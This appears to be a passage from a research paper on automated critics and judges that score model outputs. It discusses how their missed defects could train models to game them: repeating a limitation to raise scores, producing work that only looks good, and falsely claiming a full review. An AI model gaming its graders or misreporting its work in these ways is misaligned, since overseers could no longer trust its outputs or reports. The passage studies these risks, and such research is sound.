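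Missed defects are also worse to train on than false alarms. Elasky and colleagues point out that rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where their critic helped, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on these verdicts.

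False claims of absence could also train models to repeat themselves. If a critic keeps overlooking a limitation that a report states once, a model can raise its score by stating it three times. The reports would get longer and more repetitive, and the critic would appear to have improved them. A similar harm occurred without any training in Kumar and colleagues' revision experiment, where models that followed criticism from a judge without the necessary context broke instructions they had previously met.

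A model that learns to be careful in the parts a critic checks may also be careful in the parts the critic skips, especially if the model can't tell which are which. But models can also learn a critic's habits from the scores it gives. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model whose evaluators don't check carefully might learn to produce work that only looks good, and Trębacz and colleagues list gaming the checks as a risk of automated code review. False claims of a full review may be an example, if graders who saw only the final report rewarded them.
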